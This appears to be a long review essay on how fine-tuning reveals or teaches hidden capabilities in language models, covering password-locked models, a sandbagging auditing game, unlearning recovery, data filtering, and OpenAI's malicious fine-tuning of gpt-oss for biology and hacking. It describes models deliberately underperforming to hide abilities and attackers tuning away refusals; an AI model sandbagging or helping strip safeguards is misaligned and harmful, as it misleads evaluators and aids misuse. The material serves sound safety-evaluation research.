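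The same distinction between performance and potential applies to misuse, because a person using a chatbot through a company's website gets the model's current performance, while a thief with the weights can tune it to reach its potential. For base models, Zhang and colleagues could predict the ranking after tuning from how well each untuned model predicted ordinary text written after its release (τ = 0.78). If this held for dangerous tasks, a developer could guess which base model would be most useful for an attacker to tune, without training any of them on dangerous material. The prediction was much weaker for models already trained to follow instructions (τ = 0.51), and a ranking can't show whether any of the models is above a capability threshold.

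The choice of benchmarks may have made the improvement in agreement look somewhat larger than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. The method worked badly on those benchmarks, and a developer testing for a dangerous ability can't drop a test for that reason.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) later confirmed the main finding independently, but objected that the method, supervised tuning, depends too much on the training data. They tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. Two evaluators acting in good faith could therefore place the same model on opposite sides of a cutoff because they tuned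 it on different data.

Wang and Heckel use reinforcement learning instead. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer to learn the format. It then practises on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, and is rewarded for giving whichever answer it gives most often. The correlation between two mathematics benchmarks' rankings of models rose from 0.58 to 0.91, and scores varied by less than 1% with the choice of the first question. Practising on the same questions used for scoring made little difference, since scores on one half of MATH500 were almost the same when models practised only on the other half.

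Wang and Heckel also compared base models with versions that other teams had tuned for mathematical reasoning. In those teams' published scores, the tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter model led the base model by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel's procedure, the lead nearly vanished. Some of the original gap may come from differences in testing, because the earlier scores came from other papers and the later ones from the pair's own experiments. Models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept their lead. So equal tuning doesn't erase every difference in ability, and an attacker who can copy a stronger model's answers may gain more than one who has only practice questions.

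*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports contrary evidence. It estimates models' general capability twice, once from benchmarks that AI companies had optimised for and once from benchmarks that they hadn't. The first estimate was only 0.12 units higher on the study's capability scale, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is a reason to doubt that companies greatly inflate their results by targeting particular benchmarks. It is weaker evidence against broader preparation, such as practice at answering exam questions, which would raise scores on both sets of benchmarks.

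### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some benchmarks, small models do no better than guessing, but performance improves quickly once models pass a certain size. Researchers call this emergence. It complicates safety testing because a developer may see no sign of a dangerous ability in one model and a good deal of it in the next.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the point of emergence, the amount of initial training compute a model needs to beat guessing on MMLU, depends heavily on tuning. They tuned the older models on increasing amounts of multiple-choice data and estimated this point at each stage. They measured compute in floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic.

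| Tuning examples | Compute at which models start to beat guessing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | – |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 2.3 times |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 12 times |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 23 times |

Without tuning, the ability appeared at about the scale of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. After tuning on 64,000 examples, it appeared at about the scale of a 410-million-parameter model. On GSM8K, tuning on 320,000 examples reduced the required compute by a factor of about 17. Scores also became easier to predict from compute. A simple logarithmic curve explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before tuning and 95% after.

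The jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave partial credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer. They were testing an earlier explanation that emergence comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. In an earlier abstract, they wrote that emergence largely vanishes after tuning, but in the final version they wrote that it disappears gradually. The later wording fits the table better, since the smallest models still scored at chance after 64,000 examples.

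Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used the same effect for forecasting. They measured a model's strength by its loss in initial training, which is lower for stronger models, and described the shift with the equation

E(D) = k · (log D)ᵃ + b

Here D is the number of tuning examples, E is the loss at which models begin to beat guessing, and k, a and b are constants the researchers estimated from the data. They tuned weak models on datasets of different sizes to see how E changed. They then extended the curve back to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt to predict when untuned models would acquire the ability.

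The researchers fitted the curve using only versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, then checked its predictions against 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. To see how early the method would have worked, they then left out the strongest saved versions. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict emergence using models trained with about a quarter of the compute the ability required. On the other two benchmarks, which test common sense and grammar, they needed about half. Predictions from weaker models failed, some badly. On GSM8K, one prediction failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise.

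Predicting an ability from models with a quarter of the compute gives a useful but short warning. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had predicted scores from models with a thousandth of the compute, though for an ability that had already begun to improve steadily. They also tried a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS, on which even the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 solved only 0.16% of problems. They forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but couldn't check this because no larger Llama 2 exists.

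The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to look for early signs without tuning, using a measure sensitive enough to detect very small improvements. The method's developers tested it only on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters.

These results weaken any claim to rule out a dangerous capability because a model scores no better than chance. A modest amount of tuning may be enough to produce the ability, and in some of Snell and colleagues' experiments a few hundred examples were enough to move the point of emergence. Beating chance is still far from matching an expert, so such a shift wouldn't necessarily take a model past a cutoff based on human experts. But the developer could no longer rely on the chance-level score and would have to measure how well the tuned model performs.

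A model's failure is also weak evidence about the next model of the same size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten training runs at each of several model sizes. Runs at the same size differed only in their random starting points. The same ability appeared at different times in different runs, and it never appeared in some runs of the smaller models. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. A developer that retrains a model from scratch therefore can't assume that an earlier rule-out claim still holds.

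Snell and colleagues don't know why tuning moves the point of emergence. Tuning may bring out a latent capability or speed up a change that more initial training would have caused later. The difference matters mainly for a company that keeps its weights secure.

### Using equal tuning on dangerous-capability tests

All of these studies use general benchmarks and open models, mostly small ones. The largest model has 70 billion parameters, and many date from 2022 to 2024. Today's leading models have been trained far more on answering exam questions, and the newer models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study gained much less from tuning than the older ones, so tuning might improve a current frontier model's MMLU score very little.

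A model might gain more from tuning on a task with an unfamiliar format. The nearest example in these studies is a medical benchmark on which Wang and Heckel tested small models. The models had to diagnose patients from histories, examinations, laboratory results and scans. Google's 4-billion-parameter MedGemma rose from 69% to 86% after tuning, and two tuned models from another family did about as well as human doctors. The tuning procedure gave the models only one correct answer, so they must already have had most of the medical knowledge. Laboratory troubleshooting resembles diagnosis in some ways, and an untuned model's score on it could also be too low because the format is unfamiliar.

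A higher score after tuning can also be spurious. In one run without the initial practice question, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases, which was enough for 25% accuracy. Snell and colleagues saw a milder version of this on GSM8K, where always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%. Evaluators need to read a tuned model's answers as well as count the correct ones.

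Suitable training data is also scarce. Zhang and colleagues used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, which is more than OpenAI's four sets of biology questions contain in total. Wang and Heckel's method avoids the shortage by rewarding the most common answer, but this doesn't work for writing code, where two correct programs can look quite different, so it can't be used for many hacking tests. Snell and colleagues add that tuning may help less when a task requires an agent to combine many skills.

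Outside evaluators often can't tune a company's model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative that leaves the model unchanged. It rates each question's demands on 18 scales, including how unusual the question is, and uses the ratings to predict whether a model will succeed on new questions. This can help show whether a model does well only on familiar kinds of question, but it doesn't measure what the model could do after an attacker had trained it.

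A developer that can tune several models can compare them after equal tuning, which a fixed cutoff doesn't allow. It could give the same training on a dangerous task to a new model and an older one whose weights have been public for some time. If both then score the same, releasing the new weights probably adds little to what attackers already have. The comparison requires the same preparation for both models, but in its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI had not tuned the rival models.

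Tuning every model with the same settings can leave some below their best. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that their standard settings lowered the scores of several models, including Llama 3 8B, so they cut the learning rate to a tenth for those models. Otherwise, they would have underestimated what these models could do. A developer making a rule-out claim should look for the best settings for its own model, as an attacker would, even if that makes the comparison with other models less equal.

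## Experiments in which the true ability is known

The studies of equal tuning had no independent measure of each model's true ability. When an older model caught up with a newer one after tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems, nobody could say how much mathematical ability the older model already had. An evaluator must know a model's true ability to show that its untuned score is too low or its tuned score too high. A few research groups have therefore built models whose abilities they know. Some trained a capable model to hide a skill, others tried to remove knowledge from a finished model, and one group trained models from scratch without teaching them a particular subject.

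### Abilities that are present but hidden

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. An unsuspecting evaluator would see only the score without the password, but the researchers could also measure the score with it, which shows what the locked model can do. They tuned each model without using the password and checked how much of the gap between the two scores this closed.

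They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, a prompt can ask the model to translate as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. By this definition, a model doesn't yet have a skill that it would learn only after a little tuning.

| Task | Problems | Ability recovered by tuning on good demonstrations |
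|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Most of it, often from one demonstration |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Most of it, often from one demonstration |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | Fast improvement at first, but well short of the full ability |
| MMLU multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Most of it, after a few hundred demonstrations |

The researchers scored the locked models, which had about 7 billion parameters, on a held-out fifth of the problems. MMLU probably needed more demonstrations because each answer is a single letter, which contains less information than a written-out solution and is easier to memorise.

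The shortfall on explaining errors probably arose because the model couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. The researchers had trained its hidden ability with reinforcement learning, which works better on this task than tuning on those explanations. When the demonstrations came from the strong version of the same model, tuning recovered nearly all the hidden ability on all four tasks. Models tuned on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of their hidden ability, and adding more demonstrations didn't help.

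Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, for which the company tuned the model on demonstrations by an earlier Claude. A low score after such tuning may partly reflect the earlier model's limits.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining errors. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that rarely gave correct answers, so there was little to reward. Models that had learned to produce random text when not given the password didn't recover at all. Even where the method worked, it took a lot of grading. In each of 50 rounds, one version had the model write 640 answers and learn from the best 64. That is 32,000 graded answers for a task where one good demonstration was often enough.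 Combining reinforcement learning with demonstrations of middling quality often gave high scores in fewer steps.

An evaluator may have good demonstrations for only part of a subject. Tuning on 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics worked as well on the other branches as tuning on demonstrations from every branch. Tuning usually carried over even when each branch had its own password, though results on MMLU varied by subject. But demonstrations from a field that was not locked were not very effective. This fits Redwood Research's argument that tuning can stop a model from holding back only if the model also holds back on the training tasks.

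Fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, so a lock added to a finished model might be unusually easy to undo. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues compared very small models locked from the start of training with others locked afterwards. The task was to apply a series of simple functions to numbers. The models locked from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still not many.

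These experiments are good evidence that tuning can reveal an ability, but they had little chance of showing that tuning can exaggerate one. The researchers deliberately made the hidden abilities as strong as they could, which left a tuned model little room to score higher. They also warn that a naturally hidden ability may be harder to bring out than one they had just trained into the model.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made the lock harder to bypass by training the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password was missing. Prompting still brought out the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so on a code-writing task. Researchers are still testing new elicitation methods on both kinds of locked model, as in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional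 networks* (2026).

### Whether tuning also raises the scores of honest models

Real evaluators don't know in advance which models are hiding abilities. To imitate their position, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team prepare five models and another try to identify the sandbaggers. The researchers came from UK AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three did not sandbag, but two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to mislead the auditors.

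The auditors first spent 160 hours of work on the models without training them. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Prompting helped little because some honest models improved more than Cedar did with new prompts, including apparently random ones.

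The auditors then had another 80 hours, with tuning allowed. They mostly tuned the models on a single correct solution written by Claude, in the hope that so little training would bring out a hidden skill without improving the honest models. This time they got two of the five right. They identified Cedar because its scores rose sharply on the tests where it had been holding back. But they cleared Oak, which they had rightly suspected in the first round, because they didn't have time to tune it on hacking exercises, and tuning it on reasoning and programming questions left its hacking score unchanged.

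After the game, the researchers tuned Oak on one solved hacking exercise, and its score rose by about 35 points.

| Model | Test | Improvement with the password | Improvement after tuning on one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak (sandbagging) | Hacking exercises | 13 points | About 35 points |
| Baobab (honest) | Graduate-level science questions | No password | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B (honest, used for comparison) | Part of a reasoning benchmark | No password | 10 points |

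Tuning raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing, and it raised Oak's score by much more than the gap the password had revealed. Tuned copies of Cedar also scored higher than Cedar did with its password. Part of these gains may be luck, because the auditors kept whichever version did best on the test itself. In a few cases, the gain clearly had nothing to do with general ability. For example, most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after one example game, because the computer opponent always made the same moves and the models could repeat the winning game.

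Oak's extra 22 points are probably not all luck, even though the test had only 78 exercises. I think they more likely come from better use of the tools than from new expertise, because one solved exercise contains little general knowledge of hacking.

The password restored only the model's ordinary performance, which may have understated its ability for the same mundane reasons that any untuned score can. If so, the tuned score was the better estimate of what an attacker could get out of Oak, although it greatly overstated how much the model had been holding back.

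Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend tuning to remove sandbagging, which it did for both sandbaggers, but consider it less reliable for detecting sandbagging. A developer can't tell from the size of a 10-point gain whether the model was sandbagging.

The auditors also trained the models not to refuse, much as developers do to make helpful-only versions. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's test scores improved, and most dropped. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had brought out hidden abilities this way, often with training material closer to the test. A rule-out claim based on a helpful-only model could therefore be false if the model hides the ability by giving wrong answers.

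The game involved only a few models, and both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model. Password-locked models follow a fixed rule, and Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might resist tuning.

### Knowledge suppressed after training

Developers sometimes train a finished model further to remove dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning. If an evaluator then tunes the model on the removed subject and it begins to answer correctly, the knowledge may have been there all along, or the evaluator may have taught it again.

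Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separate these possibilities by using unrelated facts. Learning the date of one historical event, for example, doesn't help a model work out whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They apply an unlearning method to all the facts, tune the model on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. If the tuned model gets the remaining facts right, they must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

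Deeb and Roger define complete removal as

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the correct answer to a question. The mutual information, I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the correct answer been 1949 instead of 1948.

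The researchers mainly used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and three unlearning methods. They tuned on 628 questions and tested on 157, then repeated the experiment with a different division of the facts. Their measure of success was

Recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after tuning) / (original model's accuracy after the same tuning)

Both accuracies are for the untaught facts. Since both models get the same practice, learning the question format doesn't favor the unlearned model in the comparison.

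For facts from the model's initial training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge. These facts included dates, general knowledge and answers to questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons and hacking. The rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing alone gives a score of 25% on four-option questions. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is 79% of the original's margin over guessing.

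The design works only if the facts are independent. To check this, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and tuned a model that had never seen them. Its best score on the untaught birthdays was 31.2%. Some of the excess over 25% is probably luck, since the researchers report the best result from several settings and put the margin of error at up to 5.5 points. This check isn't possible for facts that every available model has already learned, so for the WMDP questions the researchers had to rely on removing those that overlapped.

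Tuning was less successful at recovering birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning before applying unlearning. The recovery rate stayed high for one unlearning method but was below 35% for the other two. Knowledge added late may be easier to erase, so an experiment that uses only such knowledge could make unlearning look more effective than it is. In a harder test, the researchers trained a model to withhold some birthdays while still giving others. Tuning quickly raised its accuracy on the withheld birthdays from 35% to 83%.

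Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that even tuning on unrelated data, which can't have taught the model the missing subject, could restore almost all of its earlier performance. Rewording the questions or adding a few examples to the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold, which is further evidence that the knowledge was still there.

The unrelated-facts test has an important limitation for dangerous-capability evaluations. Deeb and Roger note that it can't be used for skills such as programming, because practising on some problems makes a model better at others. The same is probably true of laboratory troubleshooting. The test also can't prove that knowledge is gone. A model might store and hide each fact separately, and then tuning on some facts wouldn't bring back the others.

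### Knowledge the model never learned

To find out what tuning does when there is nothing to recover, researchers need a model that never learned the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for the others. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general benchmarks.

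The main test was the biology part of WMDP, whose questions cover relatively harmless knowledge related to dangerous biology. Many of the questions were too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other language models could answer about a third of the questions from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed that third, leaving 868 questions.

The researchers then checked whether the filtered model scored low because it was unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format. They trained both models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents from which they had filtered out the relevant biology.

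| Model | Score before practice | Score after practice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.6% | 45.6% | 2.1 points |
| Filtered | 33.9% | 35.8% | 2.0 points |

The gap of nearly 10 points didn't shrink. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, similar practice had almost eliminated the gap between older and newer models on MMLU. The contrast supports their view that the MMLU gap reflected a difference in preparation, because a real difference in knowledge remains after this kind of tuning. However, both of O'Brien and colleagues' models had already seen many exam-style questions in training, so neither had much left to learn about the format.

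Next, the researchers tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subject, using up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, whereas safeguards added to finished models typically fail within a few hundred steps. This tuning used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, but that is still vastly more than the single demonstration that unlocked many of Greenblatt and colleagues' models.

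Tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text gives an even clearer comparison. Models that had learned the biology and then had it suppressed quickly regained it, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. The tuning therefore restored suppressed knowledge but didn't teach the filtered models the biology.

A higher score after tuning doesn't always mean that a model has learned something true. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite biology papers to contain false information, then included them in the last stage of some filtered models' training. They expected this to make the models even less knowledgeable, but it often raised their scores. They suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at exploiting clues in the questions. This would give a developer a false alarm, because the tuned model would look more dangerous without knowing any more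 biology.

Filtering is a limited safeguard because the filtered models could still answer questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A model with a search tool may therefore not need to have learned the subject. No model in the study withstood tuning combined with such passages.

O'Brien and colleagues also argue that someone able to run 100 steps of tuning could easily run thousands more, and that finding good training material is probably the greater obstacle. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and material on truly dangerous subjects might be harder to produce.

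### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing experiment

The same question arises on a much larger scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026 after removing hacking-related data from its training text and reinforcement-learning tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the data removal.

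The removal raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19% but left most of the ability in place. AsiaOne reported that K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot kept general programming in the training, and a model that gets better at understanding and testing code probably also gets better at finding flaws in code.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. It may have kept whatever K3 knew about hacking, so it is also not a clean example of a model that never learned a subject. If it kept that knowledge, a small amount of tuning might recover much of the missing 9.5 points, but closing the gap could take longer if it comes from practice that only the unfiltered version had.

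Apparently no one has published a measurement of what tuning restores. Moonshot is in the best position to make one, because it has both versions and the test. It could tune K3.1 Pro on increasing amounts of separate hacking practice and record how much the model needs to reach 90.5%. It would also need to give the unfiltered version the same tuning, since that version's score might rise too. The result matters because Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4, and anyone who has them can tune the model. The 81% score applies only to the model as Moonshot built it.

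### Telling recovery from teaching

The experiments with password-locked and unlearned models support the view that tuning reveals ability. *Deep Ignorance* supports the view that tuning can also teach, but suggests that teaching a missing body of knowledge takes far more material. The sandbagging game is harder to classify, because the tuned models exceeded their known abilities and nobody established why.

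The amount of tuning is therefore useful evidence, though not proof, of whether a model already had an ability. A large gain from a few examples usually suggests that it did, as Donoway and colleagues' work on measuring what models learn would also suggest. However, the tic-tac-toe result shows that one example can be enough to beat a badly designed test.

A developer could apply some of these designs to a model whose ability it doesn't know. Tuning on unrelated text is an inexpensive first step, and any resulting improvement on a biology test can't come from newly taught biology. For factual knowledge, the developer could then tune on some facts and test on unrelated ones. It could also give the same tuning to a filtered model. If the original model's score rises from 40% to 60%, as in the earlier example, and the filtered model's rises by four points, that would suggest that about four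 of the 20 points came from new knowledge or test-taking tricks. This estimate is rough, since a large model may learn more than a small one from the same material.

Practical skills are the hardest case. Most of these experiments use factual questions or short problems with clear answers, and none includes a model known to have the knowledge behind a skill such as laboratory troubleshooting but not the skill itself. An evaluator who tunes a model on such a task therefore has no comparable experiment yet to help judge how much of the gain reflects ability the model already had.

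## A developer's own test: OpenAI's tuning of gpt-oss before release

The fullest published account of a developer tuning a model for a threshold decision concerns gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI tuned the larger of the pair, gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single high-end chip. The company had delayed the release in July for more safety testing, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

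Companies that released open models before this usually estimated the danger from how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker can retrain. They therefore trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They left out AI self-improvement, the third ability OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the High threshold there and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

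OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could tune gpt-oss-120b to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. The answers can differ, because if a rival's open model had already reached High, gpt-oss could reach it too and still add little to what attackers had.

### The assumed attacker

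The attacker in the study understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect training data in the dangerous field and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Wallace and colleagues assume that this attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The assumption is mostly about expertise, because a seven-figure budget could cover the computing. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. At that price, $1 million would buy 500,000 hours, about a quarter of the original run, which is a generous allowance for extra training. Wallace and colleagues don't report how much computing their own tuning used, so it is hard to judge how close they came to the attacker's budget.

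This attacker is far more skilled than the novice in OpenAI's definition of High, but a skilled group could tune the model and publish the result for novices to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, warns of this route. Part of this is already routine. Transformer counts hundreds of versions of gpt-oss that other people have stripped of refusals and put online.

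OpenAI's tuning had two stages. In the first, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and after the researchers adjusted the training settings, the model did as well as before on general benchmarks such as GPQA. In the sandbagging game, by contrast, similar training lowered most of the models' scores.

In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on tasks from the dangerous field, using the same reinforcement-learning system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. They expected this to improve particular skills but not to change the model dramatically overall, because gpt-oss had already had a great deal of general reinforcement learning.

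### What the biology training had in common with the tests

OpenAI trained the biology version to search the web while it reasoned, because browsing had substantially raised scores on such tests before. The public training sets were the biology questions from GPQA, the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, BioLP-bench (a test of how well models understand laboratory protocols) and Cloning Scenarios, part of the biology benchmark LAB-Bench. OpenAI added several sets of its own, including one on unwritten laboratory knowledge that it had made with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. For another, OpenAI used its reasoning model o3 to insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them.

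The researchers then scored the model on four main tests. Three are the text-only tests that OpenAI later used for GPT-5.6: ProtocolQA, on errors in published protocols; TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished ones; and the private multiple-choice set on unwritten knowledge. The fourth consists of long-form questions about biological threats, with answers graded by a model against detailed marking schemes. Several of the training and scoring sets share an origin.

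| Origin | Used for training | Used for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | Cloning Scenarios | ProtocolQA, rewritten to require short written answers |
| OpenAI with Gryphon Scientific | Brainstorming about unwritten knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on unwritten knowledge; long-form questions |
| Protocols available online | Protocols with errors inserted by o3 | ProtocolQA |
| Protocols from scientists' own laboratory work | – | TroubleshootingBench |

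Cloning Scenarios and ProtocolQA both come from LAB-Bench, but they are different kinds of task. The set built from errors that o3 inserted is much closer to ProtocolQA, since both start from protocols available online and both require the model to work out what went wrong. OpenAI blocked the websites where a browsing model could look up ProtocolQA's source material, used a classifier to flag possible cheating and read every flagged case. These precautions apply during the test, so they can't reveal whether the same protocol was in the training set, and Wallace and colleagues don't describe any check for that. They do report dropping a few hacking exercises from the validation set because the exercises also appeared in their other sets.

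The multiple-choice set is private, so gpt-oss is unlikely to have seen the questions. But if the same Gryphon specialists helped write both the training and the scoring material, the model could have learned their style, as it could from a benchmark's own training split.

Any overlap would have raised the tuned model's scores, so it matters little for OpenAI's rule-out claim, which depends on the tests the model still failed. If a rival developer had used the same high scores to argue that gpt-oss was dangerous, the missing check for overlap would have been a serious gap.

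### Biology results

The tuned model did better than the experts on long written answers but worse at finding errors in protocols. The table combines results from the paper and the model card. The o3 in the comparison is a helpful-only version, and the other open models are DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert scores | Tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
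|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Unwritten knowledge | 80% for the most common answers; 63% at the 80th percentile | Between the two | One point above | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54% at the 80th percentile; 42% median | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

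The model card differs from the paper on one point: it lists o3 first on unwritten knowledge. The researchers tuned a version of gpt-oss from shortly before its training ended, so the two documents' numbers aren't exactly comparable. A one-percentage-point lead on a 60-question test also amounts to less than one question.

The choice of expert score matters more. OpenAI uses the experts' most common answers as its baseline for unwritten knowledge, but the 80th-percentile expert for the protocol tests. If it had used the 80th percentile for both, the baseline for unwritten knowledge would have been 63%, and every model in the comparison would have passed it, including gpt-oss before tuning. With the baseline OpenAI used, gpt-oss fell short even after tuning. One argument for the higher baseline is that a group's most common answer is a reasonable stand-in for what a team of experts knows.

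Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. This is clearest on the long-form questions, where the released model scores zero because it refuses to answer, while the tuned one beats the experts. On ProtocolQA, the model scored low even though OpenAI found that it never refused, and training on similar problems didn't bring it up to the experts' level. This suggests that gpt-oss lacked some of the ability and couldn't easily learn it from this material.

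To look for hidden ability, the researchers also had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, but this did not improve its results on either test they tried. They then looked at whether an attacker could gain much by restoring the biology data that OpenAI had left out of the initial training. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. Wallace and colleagues conclude that restoring the missing data may offer attackers no quick gains.

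That inference is fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter lowered their model's score on a biology test by about ten points, so perhaps OpenAI's filter removed too little to make a difference. Wallace and colleagues list as a limitation of their study that training on the filtered documents might have improved the model further.

SecureBio ran four more tests with OpenAI, including a 101-question, text-only version of its virology test. On average, tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. This is slightly less reassuring than the results of OpenAI's own tests, in which o3 was usually ahead. According to the model card, however, SecureBio found o3 better in overall reliability and depth.

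### Hacking results

For hacking, OpenAI used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden string of text. The researchers sorted exercises from public competitions into high-school, college and professional levels, plus an unsorted group. They trained gpt-oss on a total of 264 exercises from all the groups except the professional one, used a separate benchmark called Cybench to decide when to stop, and kept the professional exercises for the final score. They published no high-school or college scores for the tuned model because it had trained on those exercises. This division is cleaner than the one in biology because the model did not train on Cybench or the professional exercises, though all the sets come from similar competitions.

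The tuned model did slightly better than the original on the professional exercises, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored three points below o3. OpenAI also ran tests on five simulated networks, where a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them unaided.

Wallace and colleagues explain the small gain convincingly. The two changes that helped most in biology did little here, because gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks and browsing was of little use. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts, and what it found helped in only 4%. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools or abandoning promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. Because gpt-oss already had extensive training in working as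 an agent, a few hundred hacking exercises did little to correct these habits.

The researchers also tried imitation of successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, and a set-up in which the model proposed several next steps and picked the best. No method added more than four points. They then estimated what an attacker could achieve by brute repetition. They fitted this equation to the share of exercises that the model solves at least once in k attempts:

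pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

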